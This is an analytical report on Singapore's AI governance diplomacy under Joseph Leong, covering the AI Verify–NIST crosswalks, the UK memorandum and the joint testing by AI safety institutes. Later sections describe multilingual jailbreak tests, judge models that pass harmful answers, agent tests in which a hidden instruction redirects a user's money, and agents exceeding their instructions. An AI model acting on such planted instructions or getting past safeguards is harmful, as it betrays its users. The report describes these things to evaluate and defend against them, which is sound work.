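# Joseph Leong and Singapore's International Cooperation on AI Governance

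## Leong's role and his argument for working with other countries

Joseph Leong is a Singaporean civil servant and former naval officer. He was the most senior official in the country's digital ministry from 1 April 2022 until 1 April 2026, when he moved to the Ministry of Defence. During that time Singapore took an active part in international work on AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and tests by which governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It matched its AI testing framework to the American one, signed an AI safety agreement with the United Kingdom and joined the international AI summits. It also led the drafting of an AI guide for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a group of 11 states that decides by consensus. Leong has published very little about this work under his own name.

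### The post and the man

A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a Singapore ministry, responsible for running it, advising the minister and making sure officials carry out the government's decisions. The minister is a politician who answers to Parliament for the ministry's policy and can publicly defend or change it. A permanent secretary gives advice in private and must be able to serve the next minister too, so in public he or she normally explains settled policy without voicing personal doubts.

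This is customary for permanent secretaries, though they sometimes give speeches. Tan Chorh Chuan, for example, welcomed delegates to an international AI conference in Singapore while he was permanent secretary for national research and development (*Welcome Speech by Professor Tan Chorh Chuan*, 2024). But Josephine Teo, the minister, has usually spoken for Singapore on AI abroad. In February 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told her that he saw her "at every single AI summit in the world" (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, 2026). Leong also had a deputy for international work, Poon Hong Yuen, whom MDDI's *Senior Management* page lists as deputy secretary for "Digital Economy & International".

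Leong came to the ministry from defence and intelligence. According to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointment* (2019), he joined the armed forces in 1990, rose to rear-admiral, and served as fleet commander and director of military intelligence. He then directed the Security and Intelligence Division, Singapore's foreign intelligence service. In 2019 he became second permanent secretary for communications and for cybersecurity, while also holding a senior defence post. He took over the ministry in 2022.

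When Leong took over the ministry, he inherited its foreign programme. The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022) credited his predecessor, Yong Ying-I, with strengthening "digital diplomacy on the international front". Leong's successor, Chng Kai Fong, had been a senior colleague in the ministry since 2022. The division's *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026), which announced Leong's move to defence, also named the diplomat Foo Chi Hsia as the ministry's new second permanent secretary, a post Foo also holds in the foreign ministry.

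### The ministry, its agency and the missing AI law

The ministry is the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), called the Ministry of Communications and Information until July 2024. The OECD's speaker profile *Hong Yuen Poon* lists its responsibilities as the digital economy, digital society, digital government, digital security and the government's public communications. One of its agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does the detailed work on AI governance and develops Singapore's frameworks and tests.

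IMDA's best-known product is AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit for checking an AI system against 11 governance principles, including transparency, explainability and reproducibility. An organisation runs standardised tests on its system and completes a set of checks on its own processes. IMDA designed the toolkit for older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify or predict, and later added Project Moonshot to test large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

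Singapore has no general AI law. In ETHOS's *Governing AI* (2025), Lee Wan Sie and Nur Syahidah Sahrom set out the position of MDDI and IMDA and give two reasons for this. AI is changing too fast for anyone to anticipate every risk, they write, and a law that comes too early may be ineffective or impossible to enforce. They also think existing law already covers much of the harm. The government can order a correction to a false story online whether or not AI produced it, and employers remain accountable for biased outcomes in the workplace even if a model caused them. Where they find gaps, they would rather amend existing law, as Singapore did when it made "sextortion" (threatening to distribute someone's intimate images) a specific offence. They do not rule out a general law later.

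### The essay of January 2025

Leong's own essay, *AI in the Public Service: Here for Good* (2025), appeared in the same issue of ETHOS, a journal of Singapore's Civil Service College. The issue was devoted to AI in the public service, as is most of the essay. Leong writes about a drafting assistant for officials who deal with the public, a platform on which agencies can make their own chatbots, and regular "AI Wednesdays" at which officials compare experiments. He wants agencies to rethink how they operate instead of doing the old work slightly faster. His case for working with other countries takes up one paragraph in the last third of the essay, with some support from the paragraphs around it. He writes as "we" throughout, which makes it hard to distinguish government policy from his own opinion.

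Companies outside Singapore build and deploy most AI technology, so Leong argues that "there is only so much our domestic laws can do". A substantial part of his ministry's work is therefore to join the international effort on AI rules and norms "as early and substantially as possible".

Leong also argues that the agencies responsible for particular fields should take part in international work on AI. Many uses of AI are specific to one field, and he thinks only the agency that knows the field can govern them well. Each of these agencies has foreign counterparts and its own international meetings. Leong names no specific agencies, but the companion article by Lee and Nur Syahidah mentions two that have written AI guidance for their sectors: the Monetary Authority of Singapore for finance and the Ministry of Health for medicine. Under Leong's approach, a financial regulator would discuss AI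 with financial regulators abroad, while the digital ministry would supply common frameworks and testing tools. The agencies share what they know at a regular roundtable on AI governance.

Leong reasons about risk in a similar way, though only for the government's own systems. Most official tasks carry little risk, he writes, and the government has cut its IT compliance rules for them. Critical services need stronger safeguards and a more cautious approach. He leaves decisions about the cases in between to the heads of agencies, "because no one else can own the risk calculations". He does not propose these tiers as a model for international rules, but his approach to working with other countries shares the preference for letting the people closest to a use judge it.

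Leong also makes an economic argument. AI could help with transport, energy, health care and the needs of disadvantaged people, but he warns that leaving such problems wholly to commercial interests could result in market failure, where private trade leaves society worse off than it need be. He therefore sees "a defensive role for governments, both nationally and internationally", in which they bring in the right expertise and make sure that the solutions serve the public. The usual economic case for international AI rules concerns harm that crosses borders, as when a developer in one country gains from releasing a risky system and people elsewhere suffer part of the harm. Leong uses the idea of market failure more narrowly here, worrying mostly that valuable things will not get built. In his next paragraph he turns to harms and promises governance frameworks, good testing and, where necessary,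 regulation, but he doesn't connect them to the market-failure argument.

His one example of international action is the Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence for the Global Good, which the government held in December 2023. He says it was meant to gather experts from around the world who believed that AI should serve the public good. He does not report any decisions or results from the conference. Minister Josephine Teo opened the 2025 meeting. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, she told the experts that the need to manage risks would grow as models became more powerful and easier to obtain.

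### Does a voice bring influence?

Leong's first step is sound if read narrowly. Any country can regulate what firms sell and what people do within its borders, wherever the product came from, as Singapore does in the examples of false news and workplace bias. Domestic law has much less influence over decisions that a developer makes abroad before release, such as what data to train on or which dangerous abilities to test for. A country with a very large market can still influence those decisions by threatening to shut a product out. Singapore, with "just 6 million people" (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*), has less leverage because a foreign company might simply withdraw. Leong's premise about where the technology comes from has also held up, since the two frontier models he chose as examples in a July 2026 speech, Anthropic's Mythos and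 OpenAI's GPT-5, are both American.

The second step of Leong's argument relies on two assumptions he doesn't argue for. Early participation can make up for the limits of domestic law only if international rules reach developers whom Singapore's law cannot, and if Singapore can change what those rules contain. An international norm gains force over a company when the company's home government makes it law, a big market requires compliance, customers write it into contracts, or the company decides to follow it. In all four cases the pressure comes largely from someone other than Singapore, so a small state that helps draft a norm has a say in the text but little control over whether it binds anyone.

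Technical standards are probably the best route from one to the other, and they are also where Leong's insistence on being early makes the most sense. Regulators who need a way to test AI systems often adopt an existing method, so whoever wrote that method helps decide what counts as compliance. TechNode Global reports that Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, signed a memorandum with the standards bodies of Britain, South Korea, Australia and Canada as part of an effort to shape AI norms before formal regulation arrives, an approach the industry calls "pre-standardization". Such a memorandum does not bind developers, and its value depends on whether regulators in larger markets later adopt the resulting methods.

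Singapore is holding off on a general AI law because the risks are still unclear, yet it wants to help write international rules on the same risks as soon as possible. These positions are somewhat in tension, but they are compatible as long as the international texts are voluntary and easy to revise, as Singapore's own frameworks are. However, a text that is easy to revise is also easy for a developer to ignore, so the flexibility that makes it prudent to write rules early also makes them a weaker answer to the problem Leong starts from.

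Participation is still useful because officials who sit in on the drafting learn early what other governments will ask for and can shape Singapore's own tests to match. The aim is interoperability, which means that work done to meet one country's AI rules or tests also counts, at least in part, towards another's. This would save a Singaporean company money even if no foreign developer ever changed a model. That benefit is more modest than influence over the companies that build the technology, but much more likely. Neither Leong nor the companion article cites a developer that altered a product because of a rule Singapore helped write.

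### Starting with two countries

Leong does not say in what order Singapore should pursue international cooperation, but Lee and Nur Syahidah do. They call AI an "issue without a passport" and say that what happens in other countries can affect Singapore however good its domestic tools are. They propose starting with technical projects between Singapore and one other government, which let Singapore "start small and move quickly with like-minded partners as pathfinders" for cooperation among many states. Leong's essay is broadly compatible with this strategy but does not commit him to it.

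Two governments can compare their testing methods item by item and resolve the differences without waiting for dozens of others. If the result works, they can present it to a larger forum as something they have already tried, which is a better starting point than a statement of principles. Completed technical work may be the most useful contribution a country with little influence can make to a negotiation.

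The argument is weakest in its reliance on "like-minded" partners, who agree quickly because they already think alike. A wider forum includes governments with other laws, fewer specialists or a different view of what AI rules are for. The article names both the United States and China as partners. It describes shared information and consultation on AI security, safety and standards with the United States, and a dialogue with China to improve each side's understanding of the other's approach. It isn't obvious that a project with either country would make it easier to reach an agreement that includes both. The article gives no example of a two-country project that had already grown into a broad agreement, though in January 2025 most of the projects were too young for that to count heavily against the argument.

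They are more explicit than Leong about developers, and also quite modest. They call the ASEAN guide a "signal" to the people who build AI and write its rules to keep Southeast Asia's needs in mind. They also admit that MDDI and IMDA "cannot be everywhere at once" and ask every public officer to act as an ambassador on AI when meeting foreign colleagues. Leong's point about sector agencies and their counterparts relies on much the same division of labour.

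### Leong's other public words

There is no known speech, panel remark or press quotation by Leong on international AI cooperation from his years at the digital ministry. The available records from that time cover other subjects. In October 2022 he received China's coordinator for cyber affairs during Singapore International Cyber Week, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China (2022) reported that both sides thought closer digital cooperation essential. The ministry's note quotes neither man and doesn't mention AI. The following March, as chairman of Singapore's government technology agency, Leong thanked its departing chief executive in a statement from GovTech (2023).

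After leaving his earlier post, Leong spoke as permanent secretary for defence at the official dinner of the Digital Defence Symposium in Singapore on 20 July 2026. His audience included defence officials, military commanders and academics, many of them from abroad. Leong (2026), in *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, described AI agents as "synthetic actors" that evaluate, decide and execute at machine speed, and warned that one person with such a model can now do in minutes what used to take a team months. He insisted on human accountability for what these systems do: "Machines cannot carry responsibility — people and institutions must."

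His case for international norms in that speech differs from the one in the essay. In 2025 he started from the problem that a small country's law is weak against technology from elsewhere, while in 2026 he started from rivalry between states. He said each side has reason to build up its cyber and information capabilities, but unrestrained competition puts them all at risk of escalation and mutual harm. He proposed dialogue, confidence-building and shared norms as the remedy, because the absence of rules in the digital domain "does not create freedom" but "creates danger."

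That is arguably the stronger argument, since it gives even the powerful a reason to want rules. But Leong was talking about a different set of rules, 11 United Nations norms on how states should behave in cyberspace. ASEAN endorsed these norms in 2018, and they place no duties on AI developers. He wanted the region's defence ministries to start applying them, and promised that Singapore would work on guidelines for this when it chairs the ASEAN defence ministers' meeting in 2027.

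Leong used the words "bridge" and "inclusive" that evening when describing a cybersecurity centre that serves ASEAN's defence ministries, which he hoped would become "a bridge for practical cooperation". The call for inclusive and interoperable AI governance came from the minister, Josephine Teo. She had presented Singapore's view two weeks earlier, on 7 July, at a Geneva session on that subject (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*).

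## How Singapore's AI tests were matched to the American framework

The best early example of starting with one other government is a three-page table, called a crosswalk, from October 2023. It links items in AI Verify to items in the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

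### What a company does under each framework

AI Verify is mostly a long questionnaire. Under each of its 11 principles, the *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets outcomes to achieve, processes for achieving them and the evidence a company should keep. One transparency process, for instance, is to tell the people concerned that a product uses AI, and the evidence is the correspondence telling them. The company marks each process "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. Going by its totals, the online version from the AI Verify Foundation, which oversees the toolkit, has 106 of these checks.

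The rest is software that tests the model itself. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, which apply only to supervised learning models, those trained on labelled examples. The toolkit then combines the test results and questionnaire answers in a report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is 71 pages long and covers a mock model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The framework sets no thresholds for passing or failing.

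NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023, with no questionnaire and no testing software. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set the policies, responsibilities and culture for handling AI risk. This function runs through the other three.
- **Map:** establish what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. A company should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead with it.
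- **Measure:** assess and track the risks, with tests before release and regularly afterwards.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most, and respond to them.

The functions are divided into 19 categories, and each category into subcategories that describe more specific outcomes. Under Govern 2.3, for example, a company's executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Companies may choose which categories and subcategories to apply, and a separate playbook suggests ways to achieve the outcomes.

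Most of the difficulty in matching AI Verify to the AI RMF arises because AI Verify mainly produces evidence about a particular AI system, while much of the AI RMF concerns how the whole organisation behaves.

### The crosswalk of October 2023

IMDA and NIST made the crosswalk table together. According to *Explaining the Crosswalk*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), an American think tank on data policy, NIST was still organising public workgroups on its framework when Singapore released AI Verify in 2022. The two agencies then began cooperating under the Singapore–US Partnership for Growth and Innovation, and published the crosswalk on 13 October 2023. FPF credits the agencies and doesn't mention Leong.

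The crosswalk was published the same week as the first US–Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue in Washington. The agenda also covered digital payments, quantum technology and military use of commercial technology. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reported that the governments planned a joint AI governance group to "advance shared principles" and exchange information. They also promised to consult each other on international AI standards and support joint research on AI safety and security. The article does not give the group's membership, timetable or powers. The crosswalk is easier to assess than the rest of the announcement because it was a finished product.

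The left column of the table in NIST (2023) lists the 19 American categories, and the right column lists the relevant AI Verify items by principle and number. For example, Safety is principle 4, 4.3 is an outcome under it, and 4.3.1 is one process for reaching that outcome. Where only one process is relevant, the table gives its full number. An entry such as "Safety 4.1–4.6" means everything in those sections helps with the American category.

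Few items match one to one. Accountability 9.1.1, on adapting a company's existing structures and rules, appears under both Govern 4 and Govern 5. Transparency 1.2.4, on consulting end users early in development, appears in six rows, including the one for Measure 4, which is about finding out whether a company's risk measurements work. Consulting users early might help with that, but only a little. The table doesn't show how strong each match is, so readers can't use it to tell loose connections from close ones.

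The table has an entry for every American category, but it omits AI Verify's technical tests because, as FPF explains, the AI RMF had no testing toolkit to match them to. A company can still use the test results. Its fairness scores, for example, are useful evidence for Measure 2.11, the subcategory on bias. Six rows also refer to "Organisational Considerations", a heading outside AI Verify's 11 principles. In January 2024, FPF's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) still marked all six items "In development".

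The third gap is that the table covers only categories, although most of the specific American outcomes are in the subcategories. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does match NIST subcategories one by one. A company using AI Verify has to match the subcategories itself.

### What a lender could reuse under Govern 1

Suppose a Singapore lender has completed AI Verify for a credit-scoring model, and an American business partner asks whether it follows the AI RMF. Govern 1 of that framework calls for transparent and effective policies and practices for AI risk to be in place across the organisation. The crosswalk matches it to 17 AI Verify entries under nine headings: transparency, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, human oversight and organisation. The organisation entry was one of the unwritten items, so only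 16 have any content.

Comparing the wording of those checks with the seven subcategories of Govern 1 gives roughly this result:

| American outcome | What the lender can reuse | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Understand and document legal requirements | Records of following Singapore's data protection guidance (Transparency 1.1.1) and data rules or standards (Data Governance 8.3.1) | Identify American law and any other law that applies to its AI |
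| 1.2 Build trustworthy AI into company policy | Procedures for bias (Fairness 7.2, 7.8) and security (Security 5.5) | Apply them across the company, beyond this model |
| 1.3 Match the effort to the company's risk tolerance | An assessment of the model's risks and their importance (Safety 4.1.1) | Decide how much risk it accepts and what each level of risk requires |
| 1.4 Set transparent rules for managing risk | Written reasons for its decisions and controls (Safety 4.1.1) | Set out a common process for its AI systems |
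| 1.5 Review the risk process regularly | Monitoring of the live model (Reproducibility 3.14.1) and a named reviewer (Safety 4.3.1) | Schedule reviews of the process itself and assign roles |
| 1.6 Keep an inventory of AI systems | Nothing directly relevant | Create the inventory and pay for its upkeep |
| 1.7 Retire systems safely | Security measures for the end of a system's life (Security 5.7) | Plan for other risks of withdrawing the system |

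The lender has good evidence for most of the outcomes but has fully met few, if any, of them, because the evidence covers one credit model and Govern 1 applies to the whole company. If the lender also uses AI to detect fraud and answer customers, even a thorough file on credit scoring reveals little about how it handles those systems.

The row also appears incomplete. AI Verify's Safety 4.6, which checks the company's tolerance for risks it cannot remove, would help with Govern 1.3, but the crosswalk lists it under other categories and not under Govern 1. A careful compliance officer would find it only by reading both frameworks, which is the work the table is meant to reduce.

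### The second crosswalk, for generative AI

The 2023 table soon became outdated because neither document was written mainly for chatbots. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which suggests ways to handle the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content. IMDA then extended AI Verify to generative AI and worked with NIST on a new crosswalk, which they released in May 2025. Teo announced it at the Asia Tech x Summit in Singapore.

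The extended *AI Verify Testing Framework* marks some checks as applying only to generative AI. Under these checks, a company should label AI-generated content, reassess a model's risks after adapting it to a new use, and stop it from producing illegal or harmful material. Two checks cover content provenance, meaning records of where content came from and who changed it. Another requires safety tests using set questions and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The framework names Project Moonshot as a tool for these tests.

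NIST and IMDA's new *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is far more detailed, matching each of 212 actions from the American profile to at least one AI Verify process. It also begins to fill the gap on technical testing by matching nine actions under Measure to the red-teaming and safety-testing check. These matches still pair American instructions with Singaporean ones and do not compare test results.

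The lender's missing inventory now has a counterpart too. All three actions under Govern 1.6 map to Security 5.5.1, part of a section on identifying, tracking and protecting AI-related assets. This is a much closer match, although a list drawn up for security may not contain everything a risk manager needs.

The same number can refer to different checks in the two tables because IMDA has renumbered the checks since 2023. In 2023, "Security 5.5" meant protecting a system during deployment and monitoring, and the old crosswalk listed it under Govern 1. A lender that copied its old answer for 5.5 into the new table would appear to have an inventory when it had none. The extended framework also differs between versions, with 15 transparency checks online and 13 in the PDF.

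IMDA also brought its wording closer to NIST's. Outcome 4.10 of the extended framework, on scientific integrity in testing, reproduces the American subcategory Map 2.3 almost word for word. This makes the two easy to match and shows that NIST influenced IMDA in at least this case. Leong's case for joining international rule-making early relied partly on Singapore having a say in the rules. Adopting American text helps Singapore's companies, but it is weak evidence that Singapore shaped NIST's expectations.

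### What a match is worth

Both frameworks remain voluntary under the crosswalks. The stated purpose of the 2025 document is "supporting organisations in aligning their AI work" with both countries' recommendations. The crosswalks do not establish mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results or certificates. An American agency has no duty to accept an AI Verify report, and a company can't use a crosswalk to certify that it meets the AI RMF.

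Matching text also doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing. Suppose our lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups and approves 50 from each. By one common measure, statistical parity, the model is perfectly fair because the approval rates are equal. But suppose 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would have repaid, and the lender approved only people who would have repaid. It then approved 62.5% of the good borrowers in the first group and all of those in the second, which is a gap of 37.5 percentage points by another common measure, equal opportunity.

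Both measures are among the options NIST suggests for Measure 2.11. Under AI Verify's Fairness 7.3, the company develops a strategy for choosing its own measures, and the 2023 crosswalk matches that check to Measure 1. Two lenders could therefore choose different measures, both answer "Yes" to the check, and get opposite results from the same model. To find out whether the tests agree, someone would have to run them on the same system and compare the scores, as AI safety institutes have begun to do in joint testing.

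The usual defence of a crosswalk is that it only has to save companies money. Singapore's foreign ministry, quoted by ZDNET, said the 2023 table would "reduce compliance costs". In 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation, Teo said the new one would help businesses meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries". The frameworks are voluntary, but a customer, an investor or a company's own board can still ask for evidence. Judging by the Govern 1 example, a firm could reuse a fair amount of what it collected for AI Verify. The saving is probably largest for documents and smallest for company-wide management, where AI Verify offers less.

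There is no evidence that companies have made this saving. FPF writes that the practical relevance of the first crosswalk for firms active in both countries "cannot be overstated", but names no firm that used it and gives no estimate of the hours or money saved. The AI Verify Foundation announced both crosswalks without figures on their use. It reports that more than 30 organisations took part in a 2025 pilot for testing generative AI applications, and it has since begun accrediting testing companies. This suggests interest in testing, but doesn't show that anyone reused the results for the AI RMF. Some firms may have done so privately, since nobody has to report using a voluntary table. After three years, though, it is reasonable to expect governments that promote the crosswalk as a cost saving to provide one documented case.

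### The American side in late 2026

NIST is now revising the framework to which Singapore matched its AI tests. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a later note in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST has also begun work on a new profile for critical infrastructure and published a concept note for it in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

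The ordered changes affect the crosswalks directly. Govern 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and the 2023 table links it to checks under eight of AI Verify's principles. If NIST deletes or rewrites that category, the whole row will need revision. The changes could also affect the second crosswalk, since four of its entries concern AI's environmental impact. Singapore could keep its own checks on these subjects, but companies might no longer get credit for them under the American framework.

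The American institute that works on advanced AI has changed more than the framework so far. NIST set it up as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged.

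The centre's new priorities matter more to Singapore than its new name. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, including the spread of AI through the American economy, competition with China and an international environment that favours the adoption of American AI. A crosswalk can serve that last aim, because it helps an American supplier answer questions from a customer in Singapore. Lowering costs for Singaporean companies entering the American market is less obviously a priority for the centre. However, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the AI RMF, so the centre's new role doesn't by itself end cooperation on the framework.

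NIST is also producing more of the testing material it lacked in 2023. In July 2026 it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026)). In October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or evaluation (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026)). The following month it sought comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). All of this came after the second crosswalk, so companies have no official table for comparing the new American methods with Singapore's.

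## The UK agreement, the AI summits and relations with China

In late 2024, Singapore began testing AI systems jointly with other governments it had met through a series of international AI summits.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong represented Singapore at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. He attended remotely at the invitation of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. According to Singapore's economic development agency, EDB (2023), Lee cited AI Verify as one of the country's measures against AI risk. He also welcomed Britain's new AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, and "its cooperation with Singapore on safety testing". Singapore was one of 29 signatories of the summit's Bletchley Declaration, as Manoj Harjani notes in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*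 (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025).

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. In the same month, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. That November, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch a network that would build on the Seoul statement. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists Singapore as a founding member. Singapore became co-lead of the network's work on testing.

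Official accounts of Singapore's part in the Bletchley, Paris and India summits name Lee or Teo but not Leong. Civil servants often travel with ministers without being named in press releases, so he may have attended one of the summits, but there is no good evidence that he did.

### The memorandum with Britain

Teo and Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety in London on 6 November 2024. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists four areas of work:

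- research into safer AI systems and risk management
- international safety standards and protocols
- exchange of information between the two countries' institutes
- joint development of tests covering an AI system's whole life.

The two governments had already signed agreements on data and emerging technologies. Thian points out in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* that the new agreement gives safety much more explicit priority. Teo explained the decision to work with one partner by saying in London that global discussions take longer, "so we have to move when we are able to".

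MDDI did not say whether the memorandum is legally binding. Governments generally use memorandums for plans they don't expect a court to enforce, and MDDI announced no budget, deadline or penalty with this one. The memorandum places no duty on AI developers.

The clearest joint work since then is a set of tests that the two institutes helped lead. It is hard to know how much the memorandum contributed to the tests, because they ran under the international network and the first began in October 2024, before the ministers signed it.

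### Three institutes and one maths test

In that first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. One of the tests was GSM8K, a public set of primary-school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the first scores as 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States.

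The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the text and how much room it gave the model to reason. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 90% before the fix, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries because of a software setting.

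The institutes deliberately used different instructions on a reading-comprehension test, and the model's scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. The American team got the highest score after spending extra time improving its prompts. A crosswalk between documents would not have revealed either problem. Both tests were old and easy for the model, but that didn't matter much because the institutes wanted to compare their methods.

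### What Singapore brought to Paris

Teo represented Singapore at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the country endorsed the leaders' statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. She later said that the French hosts hadn't wanted "to focus so much on safety, but more on action". Singapore still brought three safety products, described in IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025): a joint testing report with Japan, a pilot programme for testing AI applications, and the results of a red-teaming challenge in which more than 350 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models.

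The joint testing report examined whether a model's safeguards still work when it is prompted in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and Britain were lead authors, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore and Japan led the language tests, and Britain ran separate cybersecurity tests.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the language tests. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore then ran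 the prompts on two models with publicly available weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using IMDA's Moonshot software.

A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then judged the answers, and their judgment was final if the two disagreed. On average they found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the English results were worse than those in several other languages.

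The judge model's results are probably more useful than the safety scores. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, it had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The tested model explained what the hair would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge model passed this answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewers failed it because it helped the user go ahead.

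A company that relied on an automated judge could therefore think its Japanese chatbot was safer than it is. The exact percentages are less reliable, since they come from a single run with few reviewers per language, and some translations kept foreign names and references that made the prompts unnatural. Vij and colleagues also don't reveal which model got which score, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a model.

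### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The second product was aimed at businesses. A hospital or bank connects a language model to its records and procedures, and any of those connections can go wrong, so the pilot tested whole applications rather than models alone. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test it, which meant more than checking the company's paperwork.

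The foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries. Of the 17 applications, 12 were for an organisation's own staff and five were for outside users. A person remained involved in the work of 12 of the 17.

AI Verify Foundation and IMDA released the results in May 2025, and they are mostly practical lessons about testing. Standard public test sets rarely suited a particular application, so most participants used test data made for their own. They relied mainly on human reviewers and judge models, and many warned that the judge models needed careful checking, which the language tests had also shown. The foundation recommends examining the steps inside an application as well as its final output, because a correct-looking answer can hide an earlier mistake.

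The pilot shows that companies will let outsiders test products they actually use, but it is much weaker evidence that such testing makes those products safer. The participants were volunteers, and the foundation's summary gives no overall failure rate or comparison with untested applications.

It led to further work, including an IMDA consultation on a "starter kit" of voluntary guidelines covering four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). Participants had also asked for a way to accredit testing firms. Teo said in May 2026 that Singapore was launching one, so that companies would know which firms to trust. Leong had left the ministry by then.

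### Testing agents, and the network today

The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on cybersecurity. The exercise is the closest the two countries have come to the joint testing described in their memorandum.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless requests in which the agent came across a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to someone else. The average pass rate was about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, far below the scores in the earlier language tests.

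The agents did not necessarily behave dangerously the rest of the time, because they could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to carry it out. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. The tools were simulated, and some agents noticed. The judge models did worse than before, disagreeing with human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language.

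These exercises have given Singapore a real say in how this group of governments tests AI, a kind of influence it lacks over AI developers. Singapore helped lead all three. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined them in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them by its own method. The reports on the exercises identify no changes that developers made to their models in response.

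In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The United States remains a member but is not listed as a participant in the agent exercise. In 2026, after Leong left, the members met in Seoul and completed their first good-practice guide, written for independent testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also credits Singapore's institute with a paper on testing whole AI systems, which was also the subject of the assurance pilot.

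### Is Singapore a bridge between the United States and China?

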